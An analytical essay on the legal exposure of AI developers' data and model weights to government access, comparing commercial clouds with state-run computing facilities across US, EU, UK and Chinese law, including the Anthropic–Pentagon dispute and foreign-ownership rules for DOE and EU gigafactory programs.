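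Carniaux was describing what the law could require, and he didn't admit to handing anything over. He couldn't promise never to disclose data without promising to break American law if a valid warrant arrived. A French provider couldn't make that promise about a French court either. Still, his answer matters to a developer planning years ahead, because a future government could demand data even if past governments hadn't.

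The published figures support the second half of his answer. In the second half of 2024, law enforcement agencies worldwide sent Microsoft 173 requests for its business cloud customers' data, according to CMS. Microsoft gave US law enforcement content belonging to five non-American business customers who stored their data outside the United States, none of them in the EU or the European Free Trade Association. In its report for the first half of 2025, Amazon says its cloud division has made no such disclosure to the US government since it began counting in 2020.

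Microsoft also says foreign business content accounts for 0.008 per cent of all the demands it receives, or about one in 12,500. But that total includes demands about ordinary people's email accounts, and a start-up would learn more from the share of business customers who receive a demand. That share must be tiny, because there were only 173 requests in six months.

These numbers cover only content stored outside the United States, so they don't measure the risk for a start-up in Texas that rents chips in Virginia. They also come from reports on law enforcement, which leave out intelligence demands. Those demands are secret, and US law lets companies publish the number they receive only in broad ranges.

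### Foreign intelligence

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification that describes how the agencies will choose targets and handle what they collect. The surveillance court reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year, but no judge approves the individual targets. The government then sends directives to providers, which can challenge them in the same court. Providers can be held in contempt if they lose and still refuse to comply.

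An American start-up can't be a target, because FISA treats a company incorporated in the United States as a US person. An Estonian start-up that rents from an American cloud can be, if the government believes that targeting it will produce foreign intelligence. Very few start-ups have anything that would qualify, though the National Security Agency (NSA) might be interested in a model that finds flaws in military software. Microsoft notes that the United States has long opposed using its intelligence powers to steal trade secrets. That policy is more reassuring to developers worried about commercial theft than to those whose models officials consider important for defence.

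Whether cloud data centres have to help has been disputed. The unnamed company that won in the surveillance court in 2022 reportedly ran a data centre service. The judges found that it wasn't an "electronic communication service provider" because it didn't itself let users send or receive messages, according to sources cited in NCJA's *Privacy advocates dispute data center provision in wiretap bill*. A review court considered the case in 2023. In April 2024, Congress widened the definition to include other service providers with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications, but exempted places such as hotels and restaurants.

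In a statement printed in the Congressional Record (2024), the Senate Intelligence Committee called this a "technical modification" to fill a gap that the litigation had opened. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that campaigns for limits on surveillance, thinks the new wording covers far more companies than the government needed. It argues that many of them couldn't pick out one target's messages and might have to give the NSA direct access to their equipment. A company that only houses and powers the machines a developer uses may now receive a directive.

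Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues and can go on until March 2027. By law, existing orders and directives remain in force until their own end dates, and the surveillance court had approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, as the Brennan Center points out. Providers that refuse to comply in the meantime are unlikely to succeed. Yahoo tried in 2008, after an earlier version of the law lapsed, and the court ordered it to comply.

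In November, intelligence chiefs asked Congress to restore FISA Section 702. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew it before the new Congress arrives, while Senator Ron Wyden and other critics want major reforms first, such as a warrant requirement. By 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If nothing passes, from March the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Few start-ups would meet that description. But two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary,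 to fill the gap.

### Other governments have similar powers

A developer that avoids American providers will still rent from a company subject to some government's orders. In April 2024, an Ontario court ordered the Canadian subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French cloud company, to give the police account data linked to four internet addresses on servers in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud objected that the subsidiary had no access to the data and that disclosure would break French law. A judge ruled against it in September 2025, and OVHcloud applied for judicial review. The police wanted account details, not files, but the case shows that a European provider can also be ordered to bring data across a border.

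**The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation** has applied since 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark. It lets a prosecutor in one country send a European Production Order directly to a provider in another, including a non-EU provider that offers services in the EU. The provider usually has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. Orders for content need a judge's approval and are limited to more serious offences.

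More than three-quarters of member states had missed the deadline for passing the companion legislation, according to research that DFRLab cites. Ireland, where most large American technology companies have their EU headquarters, passed its law only in July. European law may also require an American provider to hand over a file that the Stored Communications Act forbids it to disclose. The regulation has a procedure for such conflicts, but workshop participants told DFRLab that it was a loose balancing test that no court had yet applied.

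**Britain's technical capability notices** go further than the CLOUD Act in one respect. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can require a telecommunications operator, a term that includes many cloud services, to maintain the ability to carry out future warrants. This can include removing encryption that the operator itself applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the operator may not reveal that it exists. In February 2025, after press reports that Apple had received one, the company withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from British users. The government still needs a warrant to read any files, but a notice can limit the encryption a provider is able to offer.

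**China's National Intelligence Law** of 2017 is the vaguest of these powers. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for help. The law has no procedure for an independent court to approve a request or for a company to contest one. Lawyers disagree about how far it applies outside China. A Chinese cloud provider that wanted to refuse a request would have far fewer legal options than Microsoft or OVH had.

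In the American and European criminal procedures, a judge usually reviews a request for content before the provider receives it, and the provider can challenge it in court. British notices and section 702 directives get some judicial review, but the customer is unlikely to hear of them. CMS concludes that the CLOUD Act isn't strikingly different from European and British law. That is fair for criminal investigations, but the comparison leaves out intelligence collection, where section 702 gives the US government unusual reach because so many foreigners use American providers.

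### Pressure on the developer

Governments can also get what they want from a developer without ordering it to hand over data. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to change the terms of its purchases from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The facts are unusually well documented because Anthropic sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists many of them as undisputed.

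US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two restrictions were only contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see directly how the Pentagon was using Claude.

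On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Anthropic refused.

The Defense Production Act is a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept national defence orders and fill them first. Congress wrote it with steel and munitions in mind, and it isn't clear that the government could use the law to make a company sell on terms it offers nobody, let alone retrain a model or surrender the weights. Hegseth never invoked it against Anthropic, so the courts haven't had to decide. But the government could make the same threat against a developer that owns its data centre, rents from Amazon or uses a state facility.

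On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day, a senior Pentagon official emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it due process. Lin also found that Hegseth had no authority to impose what she called a secondary boycott through contractors. The threat to use the Defense Production Act weakened the government's case because it implied that the company was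 essential to national security, not a danger to it. Under the ruling, the Pentagon can still choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's information systems was a risk covered by the law, whether the department or its contractors used it. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse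 (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Outside opinion is also split. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the military's uncertainty when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, objects that the September ruling leaves contractors unsure what might count as a risk. Thayer has a point about the Pentagon's own purchases, because a customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can go elsewhere, as Lin agreed. The ban on unrelated business with contractors is harder to defend on that ground.

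That ban is the part of the dispute that matters most for computing. The Pentagon asked for wider use of Claude, not for Anthropic's weights. But Anthropic rents computing from Amazon and Google, both defence contractors, and Hegseth's announcement, read literally, would have barred them from serving Anthropic. A government could therefore cut a developer off from private computing without owning any chips. That didn't happen in this case because a court suspended the ban within weeks.

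Anthropic might have fared worse if it had been training a model on a Department of Energy supercomputer, because officials under political pressure would have controlled the machine. The department was one of eight civilian agencies that ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products, most of them within hours of the president's announcement. Those orders concerned software the agencies were using, and the court later found them unlawful.

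### What a private provider adds

The US government can already get a warrant for model weights on a private cloud, order the cloud provider to help its intelligence agencies, and threaten the developer directly. These powers support the argument that state hosting adds little exposure.

The argument is weaker when officials lack a lawful order or the patience to use one, because a private provider is a separate company with its own lawyers and a reputation to protect. Microsoft says it checks every request, rejects invalid ones, notifies customers of demands and challenges orders that conflict with the law. It also publishes counts of the requests it receives. A provider that hands over data as a favour to an official also takes a legal risk, since customers can sue over improper disclosures of their communications. By contrast, at a facility with the Department of Energy's login terms,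 the official and the provider may work for the same department.

| What the government wants | Commercial cloud in the US | Facility on the Department of Energy's terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence for a criminal case** | An investigator gets a warrant. The provider can contest it and may be able to tell the tenant. | Staff can copy the files and pass them to investigators under the login notice. |
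| **An informal look at a model** | The provider can refuse, and usually has to if the law treats weights as communications. | Authorised staff can decide to look. |
| **A disfavoured developer off the machines** | Officials have to press the provider to drop its customer. | The facility can end a user agreement itself, on 30 days' notice or less. |

Providers have won important cases by objecting to government demands, but Congress has later changed the law. Microsoft won its case over data on its Dublin server in 2016, and Congress reversed the rule with the CLOUD Act two years later. The unnamed data centre company won in 2022, and Congress widened the definition of a provider in 2024.

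For model weights, though, delaying a demand can protect a developer nearly as well as defeating it. Microsoft kept the Dublin emails from prosecutors for more than four years, by which time a language model would have lost most of its commercial value. OVH resisted for at least 17 months. A developer can't count on that much time, because courts can make a provider comply while it appeals. Yahoo complied in 2008 after the US government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day.

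Some providers will also fight harder than others. Microsoft fought the Dublin warrant up to the Supreme Court, where the government had appealed, because its foreign business depended on the outcome. A small company that rents out a few thousand chips may never have contested an order, and a large one with billions in defence contracts may not want to defend a ten-person customer in a political dispute. A start-up comparing a state facility with a private cloud should therefore ask the cloud provider how it handles government requests, and whether the contract commits it to giving notice and contesting invalid demands. If the answers are vague, the start-up has less protection to lose by moving to the state facility.

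## What protects a tenant when the government is the provider?

A tenant of a state facility has no separate company to resist officials on its behalf, but it still has some legal protection. Very little of the relevant US law stops officials from looking at a tenant's data. Most of it either limits what they may disclose or requires the government to compensate the tenant afterwards.

### A law written for private clouds

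The Stored Communications Act's ban on voluntary disclosure covers only services offered "to the public". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Searching & Seizing Computers and Obtaining Electronic Evidence in Criminal Investigation Manual*, a service is public if anyone can use it after following the procedures and paying any fee, but not if it is only for people who have a special relationship with the provider. The petroleum company UOP, for example, gave consultants from Andersen Consulting accounts on its network. When the two companies fell out, UOP passed the consultants' emails to the *Wall Street Journal*. Andersen sued and lost in 1998 because the court decided that a hired contractor wasn't a member of the public.

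A government supercomputer is harder to classify. Any company can apply to pay for time at NERSC, DOE's computing centre in Berkeley, but the facility's director or DOE must first approve the research. That looks more like a special relationship than like buying a cinema ticket, which is the Justice Department's comparison for a public service. A court would probably find that the service isn't public, though none appears to have considered the question. A hardened site that admitted only vetted developers would be even less public, so the tenants with the most valuable models could have the least protection under the Act. A state-owned cluster that any firm could rent by the hour would be more likely to be covered.

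If the Act doesn't apply, only the Constitution limits the government's access to stored files. The legal scholar Orin Kerr (2004) noted that this was already true of most government and university email accounts.

A tenant might gain little even if a court decided the service was public. A provider may disclose files with the customer's consent, and DOE's login notice supplies that consent. The U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* chapter also makes it a crime to break into stored communications, but exempts anything the provider authorises.

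The Department of Energy (2006) adopted a rule that users of its computers have no expectation of privacy, regardless of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which includes the Stored Communications Act. Congress had written the same rule in 1999 for the agency that oversees Livermore and the other nuclear weapons laboratories, and the department extended it to all its computers. The company that runs the Idaho laboratory asked the department to cover only classified systems, but the department refused.

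An agency can't normally override an act of Congress by regulation, so a tenant at Oak Ridge or Berkeley can argue more convincingly than one at Livermore that the Act still protects it. But the rule also requires users to consent in writing to access by counterintelligence and security-clearance investigators, which would weaken that argument in practice.

The rule covers any computer that DOE owns or leases, or that someone operates on its behalf. That would include the computers at a government-owned training site run by a contractor. It probably wouldn't include machines that a company owned and installed on land rented from DOE, unless the company ran them for the department.

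### Searches without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government but not by a private company's employees, so in this respect a tenant of the state starts out better protected from its provider than a commercial cloud customer. However, the amendment generally protects only people who can reasonably expect privacy, and agencies use login notices partly to remove that expectation. The California Department of Technology's *Sample Network Banner Language* (2017) lists removing the expectation of privacy as one of a notice's four main functions, and applies it to "government employees or other users".

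The best-known cases concern employees. LexPlug's *United States v. Larson* describes an Air Force major who used his office computer to contact someone he believed was a 14-year-old girl. A military appeals court ruled in 2008 that the computer's login notice had left him no reasonable expectation of privacy. Samson's *United States of America v. Mark L. Simons* reports that in 2000 another federal appeals court upheld several warrantless searches of a government employee's computer.

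An employer checking an office computer differs greatly from a host copying the main asset of a company that pays it rent. A tenant could also point to a 2009 opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The opinion concluded that login notices remove federal employees' expectation of privacy for one purpose, protecting government systems against intrusions. A tenant could argue that its own consent likewise covers little beyond security checks. The wording of many notices makes that argument difficult. The notice used by NIST, the US standards agency, allows officials to search and seize data for any lawful government purpose, and DOE's leaves the decision to its staff.

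The usual remedy for an illegal search is to keep the evidence out of a criminal trial. That wouldn't help much either if an agency copied a company's weights for its own use, because the company wouldn't be on trial.

### Secrecy and compensation

The Trade Secrets Act is more useful. Federal employees who disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their jobs. The Act applies even when an agency's leaders approve the disclosure. An official who sent a tenant's weights to a rival company would be taking a serious personal risk.

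The Act has several gaps, though. It covers disclosure, so it probably doesn't stop an agency from running the model itself. It applies mainly to federal employees, but most people who run the national laboratories' machines work for contractors such as the University of California. Their contracts require confidentiality, but the Act's criminal penalty doesn't appear to apply to them. A company also can't sue under the Act directly. It has to ask a court to set aside the agency's decision as unlawful, which it can do only if it learns of the decision in time.

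Competitors and journalists might also ask for a tenant's files under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act covers only agency records, and files that a company merely stores on a government machine may not qualify. If they do, Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether information is confidential without that assurance.

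FOIA Exemption 4 only permits an agency to withhold the information it covers, but the Trade Secrets Act usually forbids the agency to release that information. Agencies also generally have to warn a company before releasing material it has marked as confidential, which gives the company time to go to court. DOE confirmed in 2006 that its rule on privacy doesn't change what the public can obtain, so a tenant that agrees to let officials inspect its files hasn't agreed to make them public.

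US law lets the government use patented or copyrighted work without the owner's permission and pay for it later. Under section 1498 of the federal judicial code, the owner can claim reasonable compensation in a special court but can't get an injunction. The same applies when a contractor uses the work with the government's permission. If a rival used a start-up's patented training method this way on a defence contract, the start-up would have only a claim against the government. Section 1498 would cover a tenant's code, but it may not cover the tenant's model weights, because US copyright requires a human author and a computer sets the numbers. The tenant would have to rely mostly on trade-secret law to protect them.

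### What Monsanto won and lost

The leading case on what the government owes for a company's secrets concerns pesticide data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it could sell its products. In 1978, Congress allowed the EPA to use one company's data when considering a competitor's application, and to publish much of the data. Monsanto sued, arguing that this was a taking of private property without the fair payment that the Fifth Amendment requires. A trial judge agreed and barred the EPA from applying the new provisions.

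In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment if state law treats them as property, as Missouri's did. It also held that whether Monsanto had a reasonable, investment-backed expectation that EPA would keep its data confidential depended on when the company had submitted the data.

| Data submitted | What the law promised | Would publishing the data or using them for a rival be a taking? |
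|---|---|---|
| **Before 22 October 1972** | Pesticide law was silent. Only the Trade Secrets Act applied. | No |
| **22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978** | EPA could not publish data that the company had marked as trade secrets, or use them for a rival without consent, unless it disputed the marking. | Yes, unless the company received adequate compensation another way |
| **After 30 September 1978** | Companies got ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients. EPA could publish most safety data at any time. | No |

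The three periods differed only in what the government had promised. The data were much the same, and so was the harm to Monsanto if a rival got them. In the middle period, Congress had explicitly guaranteed confidentiality and exclusive use, and Monsanto had submitted its secrets on those terms. After 1978, Monsanto knew that EPA might publish its data but submitted them anyway because it wanted to sell pesticides. The Court did not regard disclosure of those later data as a taking.

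The justices split over the earliest period. The majority held that the Trade Secrets Act was "not a guarantee of confidentiality", and that a company in such a closely regulated industry should have expected the rules to change. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed. She pointed out that before 1972 disclosure was a crime and the government's policy was to keep such data secret. She saw no reason why a promise in the pesticide law should count for more than a criminal statute covering the whole government. Her argument is persuasive, but the majority's view is the law, so a tenant can't rely on the Trade Secrets Act alone.

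Monsanto also lost its injunction, because if the law authorises the government to take property for a public purpose, the owner can only sue for payment afterwards. The Court interpreted "public purpose" broadly enough to include helping competitors enter the market.

### The same rule applied to weights

Suppose the twelve-person enzyme company from earlier trains its model at a state facility. The model is worth $10 million because nobody else has it. Under a new law, an agency gives the weights to a rival with a government contract, and the model's value falls to $2 million.

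The company could probably recover the $8 million under a strong promise, such as a statute guaranteeing that officials would neither disclose marked weights nor use them for anything except running the facility. The company would have to show that its weights were a trade secret and that it had marked them as the statute required. A court would normally value the loss at the date of the taking, so the award wouldn't shrink if the model became obsolete during a slow case, but the company might run out of money before it won.

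A developer would probably get nothing under a weak promise. If it had accepted DOE's login notice and the free user agreement, it would have known that the government could inspect its files and might have unlimited rights in them. Monsanto was in a similar position after 1978, but the developer's case would be even weaker. Monsanto needed EPA's approval to sell its products, whereas a developer can usually rent chips elsewhere.

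Uploading a trade secret under weak confidentiality terms could also hurt the company's position against other firms. The Supreme Court has noted that an owner loses its property right in a secret if it discloses the secret to people who have no duty to keep it. Storing a file on a machine that nobody searches may not count as disclosure, but a competitor's lawyer would argue that it does.

NERSC's paid agreement falls between these extremes. The government would break the agreement's promise of secrecy if it gave marked weights to a rival, but it might not if it only ran the model internally. For data from Monsanto's middle period, the Court said EPA could commit a taking by using the data itself to benefit a rival, but only because Congress had promised not to use the data that way.

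The paid agreement has other weaknesses. The University of California signs it as DOE's contractor, and the government doesn't sign. DOE chose the wording, so a court might hold the department to it, but a tenant would have to win that argument before recovering anything from the government for breach of contract. The agreement also rules out consequential damages, which may include the profits a company loses when a rival gets its model. And it makes the tenant solely responsible for the security of its data on NERSC's systems.

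### Protection in the European Union

European trade-secret law gives a tenant a better chance of preventing harm. A 2016 directive lets a company seek an injunction as well as damages against anyone who unlawfully acquires, uses or discloses its secret. The wording is broad enough to include a public body. But the directive leaves in place other laws that let authorities obtain or disclose business information, so a member state could authorise access by passing such a law.

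The European Commission has already faced a similar claim. Systran, a French company, had supplied it with machine-translation software for years before the Commission hired another firm to modify a version of the program. In 2010 the EU's General Court awarded Systran €12 million for misuse of its copyright and know-how. The Court of Justice overturned the award in 2013 because the dispute was really about a contract and the General Court had no power to hear it. A tenant should therefore check which court would hear a dispute with its host.

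The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets public bodies demand companies' data in a public emergency. They can also demand non-personal data for certain other tasks set by law, such as official statistics, if they can't get the data any other way. Firms with fewer than 50 staff are usually exempt from these non-emergency demands. The public body must explain what it needs and why, and it can obtain trade secrets only where strictly necessary. In November 2025 the Commission proposed limiting demands to public emergencies.

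These limits apply when a public body asks a company for data. A state-run computing centre that already stores a tenant's files doesn't need to ask for them, so the tenant has to rely on its contract, trade-secret law and the centre's national law. The US Stored Communications Act has much the same gap.

The Data Act also requires cloud providers to take measures to prevent foreign authorities from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if this would conflict with European law. Providers must tell the customer before complying with a foreign demand, unless secrecy is necessary for law enforcement. These rules could help a Finnish start-up whose host runs on an American company's cloud services, but they don't protect it from the Finnish government. It's also unclear whether a supercomputing centre counts as a cloud provider, since the definition describes computing on demand and supercomputer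 jobs wait in queues.

### Promises that would be harder to break

A government that wanted to attract nervous developers as tenants could offer them more protection than ordinary law does. Each of the following safeguards would limit some of the host's powers, but a later government could weaken any of them.

**A statutory ban on other uses**, modelled on statistics and tax laws, would restrain disclosure and use. US agencies that collect data under a pledge to use it only for statistics can't use it to investigate the people who answered, and an official who wilfully discloses the data can face five years in prison. Congress tightened the secrecy of tax returns in 1976, after the Nixon White House tried to use them against its opponents. A similar law for computing could bar officials from using a tenant's weights for anything except running and securing the facility. It would also provide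 the kind of explicit guarantee that decided Monsanto's case.

A later Congress could repeal the ban. In 1942, Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records for the war, and the following year the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service information on Japanese Americans in the Washington area. A government can also reinterpret a ban without repealing it. In 2025, the US tax agency gave immigration officials about 47,000 taxpayers' addresses, relying on an exception for criminal investigations. A judge found that this was probably unlawful, but only three months after the officials received the addresses. A national security exception in a law on computing would be open to similar reinterpretation.

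**An independent operator** could limit the government's ability to read tenants' data, cut off their access or put pressure on their research, if it had the right to refuse requests from the department that pays it. A separate employer isn't enough, because the contractors at the national laboratories follow DOE's rules and depend on DOE to renew their contracts. An operator with its own income and a long contract would be better able to refuse. If it sold computing time to any firm that wanted it, the Stored Communications Act might also apply.

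A later government could replace the operator when the contract ended, or cut the operator's budget before then. NERSC's agreement is a small precedent for limiting the damage, because any successor to the University of California can inherit the university's obligations to users. A tenant would want the same clause and a right to remove its files before the new operator took over.

**Notice of every access** would make it harder to read or disclose the weights secretly, though it wouldn't prevent anyone from reading them. Estonia already lets residents check online which public bodies have looked up their records in many state databases. A computing facility could alert a tenant whenever staff opened the tenant's files, perhaps with a short delay for criminal investigations. The tenant could then object, prepare a claim or move its next model elsewhere.

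A later government could still order the staff to stop sending notices, and the tenant would assume that nobody had opened its files. To reduce this risk, the operator could sign a weekly statement that nobody had. If the statements stopped, the tenant would at least know that something had changed. To keep its access secret, the government would have to make the operator sign false ones.

**Audit logs held by a third party** would help a tenant prove what happened. A tenant would want the logs to record the staff's actions as thoroughly as OLCF records its users' actions. The facility could send each entry immediately to an outside auditor, such as an accounting firm, so that nobody at the facility could delete it.

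A log mainly deters secret reading and copying of a tenant's data. It can't show what an official does with a copy, and an administrator who removes a disk might leave no entry. A later government could switch off the logging or forbid the auditor to talk to tenants. But it couldn't easily erase the entries the auditor already had, and a tenant that obtained those entries could use them in court.

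**Fixed damages** would entitle the tenant to a set sum for disclosure, unauthorised use or an unjustified cut-off. The contract might set $10 million for a leak in the model's first year, $4 million in the second and $1 million in the third, because models lose value quickly. The tenant wouldn't have to prove what its model had been worth or argue about consequential damages. The sums would need to be reasonable estimates of the loss, because courts can refuse to enforce a penalty. US officials can't promise money that Congress hasn't provided, so Congress would have to approve the scheme or set up a fund.

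The deterrent would be weak if the agency that broke its promise didn't have to pay. Court judgments against the United States are usually paid from a central Treasury fund, so the agency might barely notice the cost. Taking the money from the facility's own budget would give its managers a reason to keep the promise.

A later government could still break the promise and pay damages, or try to avoid paying by changing the law. The US government tried to avoid paying in a dispute with savings banks. In the 1980s, regulators promised favourable accounting treatment to healthy banks that took over failing ones, and in 1989 Congress abolished that treatment. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract. Some of the banks were still arguing over the amount of damages 15 years after Congress changed the law.

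## Why is the choice different for foreign-owned firms?

None of these promises would help a company that the host refuses to admit. Foreign firms face eligibility rules that domestic ones rarely notice, and American and European rules define a foreign firm differently. Foreign firms that are admitted also have to worry, unlike most domestic tenants, that the host may stop them from taking their models out of the country.

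### Who may join a Genesis project

Under the US Department of Energy's sample Genesis contracts, a "Foreign Entity" can't receive project money, either directly or through another recipient, unless the department grants a waiver. The funding agreement defines a foreign entity as one that isn't incorporated or organised to do business in the United States and has no physical place of business there, so the Delaware subsidiary of a Dutch company doesn't count as one.

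The data use agreement defines foreign firms more broadly because it leaves out the physical place of business. A German company with a branch in Boston could therefore be American under one contract and foreign under the other for the same project. Incorporating a US subsidiary before applying would be safer. Both definitions treat foreign state-owned companies as foreign.

A company is ineligible if China, Russia, North Korea, Iran or Belarus owns, controls or directs it, its parent or anyone else on the project team. DOE can add countries to this list at its "absolute discretion" by unilaterally amending the contract. A firm from an allied country could therefore, in theory, lose its eligibility halfway through a project, but only if relations with that ally became very bad.

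DOE also checks for foreign influence while a project is running. Leading researchers must disclose their foreign connections, and DOE can remove a person from the project, restrict access to data or end the agreement. The company can't appeal the outcome of a review. Anyone who isn't a US citizen counts as a foreign national, including green-card holders, and the laboratories have their own access rules for foreign nationals. All the work must take place in the United States unless DOE agrees otherwise, so the Dutch parent's engineers would need DOE's permission to help from Eindhoven.

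DOE wrote these rules for projects it funds, so they may not apply to a tenant that only pays rent. Where they do apply, a foreign company's absence shows only that DOE excluded it, not that the company feared government access.

### A model the parent can't see

Suppose a Dutch company sells a language model for engineers. Its fifteen-person Delaware subsidiary joins a Genesis project and fine-tunes the parent's model on a national laboratory's records of equipment failures. The subsidiary is eligible, and it negotiates sole ownership of the new weights.

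The subsidiary is then bound by a clause called "Limited U.S. First Deployment". For two years after the funding agreement ends, it can't give the project's non-public results, or transfer any rights in them, to an entity with foreign ownership or control without DOE's written approval. This restriction covers its own parent. If the project lasts a year, the parent may have to wait until the end of year three for a model built on its own weights, and the model may not be worth much by then.

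The subsidiary's lawyer would want to settle several points before signing. The clause sets no minimum for foreign ownership, so it could cover an American start-up with one small Canadian investor. It could even cover the subsidiary itself, in which case an American partner would need approval to show the subsidiary results from their joint project. The timing is also odd, because the two years begin when the agreement ends and the clause doesn't clearly restrict the subsidiary before then. DOE is very unlikely to have meant to let the parent copy the model during the project but not afterwards.

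Results released free to the general public are an exception. The Dutch parent couldn't receive the weights privately, but if the project partners agreed to publish them, the parent and all its competitors could download them.

The rule can hurt purely American start-ups too. Many founders hope to sell their company to a larger one, but a foreign buyer such as Siemens or Samsung would need DOE's approval before it could obtain the project's results, so it would probably offer less. DOE can also end all rights and access immediately if it decides that a start-up's financial trouble creates an unmanageable danger of the results reaching one of the listed countries.

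DOE's two-year rule is understandable, since American taxpayers would be paying for research that a foreign company might otherwise use first. DOE may approve most requests from firms in allied countries, but the contracts date only from July, so companies have little experience to go on. The Dutch parent should ask DOE to write the approval into the contract before work starts. It should also keep its own copy of the base model, which the clause doesn't cover because the project didn't generate it.

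### Classified work

Under US rules for classified work, a company's owners matter as well as its place of incorporation. A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if a foreign interest has the power to affect its management in a way that could expose classified information, even if the foreign interest has never used that power. A company that wants clearance must report any foreign holding of 5 per cent or more, along with certain foreign debts, income and directors.

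A foreign parent that owns an American company outright usually has to accept one of two arrangements. Under a special security agreement, the parent keeps a seat on the board, but American outside directors with security clearances make sure it can't reach classified information. BAE Systems, the British arms company, runs its US business this way. Under a proxy agreement, the parent hands its voting rights to cleared US citizens and has little say in how they run the company. A special security agreement leaves the parent more influence, but for owners from most countries it can keep the company from working with the most secret information, including nuclear weapons data, unless officials decide that access serves the national interest.

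These arrangements suit a defence contractor with thousands of employees, but a fifteen-person subsidiary would have to recruit and pay security-cleared directors, and might wait many months for approval while its model aged.

Unclassified supercomputers don't require any of this. The proposals for hardened training sites leave open whether the sites would be classified. If everyone near the machines needed a clearance, which the government normally gives only to US citizens, most foreign-owned AI companies would be shut out in practice even if the rules formally admitted them.

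### Who may run a gigafactory, and who may use one

For the EU's planned AI gigafactories, who controls a company matters more than where it is incorporated. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), dated 28 July, require each consortium to have a lead coordinator that is incorporated in the EU and controlled by EU companies or citizens. Control means decisive influence of any kind, including through majority ownership, a veto, board seats, or commercial and financial ties. Foreign shareholders who could exercise control only by acting together also count. The Irish subsidiary of an American cloud company would fail this test, although the Delaware subsidiary of a Dutch one passes DOE's test.

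Other members of a consortium face a looser rule. Companies from OECD countries can join, and so can companies from several other countries that cooperate with the EU on technology. In a March letter, the German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) had urged EuroHPC JU to reject any consortium in which a non-European cloud company held a dominant position, but EuroHPC JU applied its ownership test only to the coordinator. It expects large cloud companies to help get the sites running and to buy blocks of capacity as "anchor customers".

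The tender is also fairly open to foreign users. Public bodies will buy only part of each site's computing time, and the EU's spending on its share is capped at 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment. The consortium sells the rest, and EuroHPC JU describes the sites as open to a "global user base". But each site must screen requests for access. If a user from outside the EU might raise concerns about the EU's strategic interests, autonomy or security, the site's Public Governance Body must approve the agreement in advance. That test is vague, so a Californian start-up with a small office in Paris would find it hard to predict the result.

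EuroHPC JU justifies these rules by arguing that companies will bring their most sensitive work to a gigafactory only if they are certain that their models will stay under their "exclusive control and governance". The protections are all aimed at countries outside the EU. Core data must stay in the EU, staff in the EU must run the critical systems, and foreign laws must not give anyone access to the site.

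The tender places no similar limits on the host state. It requires every site to be under a member state's jurisdiction, so a Finnish court could order the operator of a gigafactory in Finland to hand over a tenant's weights. But the operator is a private consortium, so it might contest an invalid order as a commercial cloud provider would.

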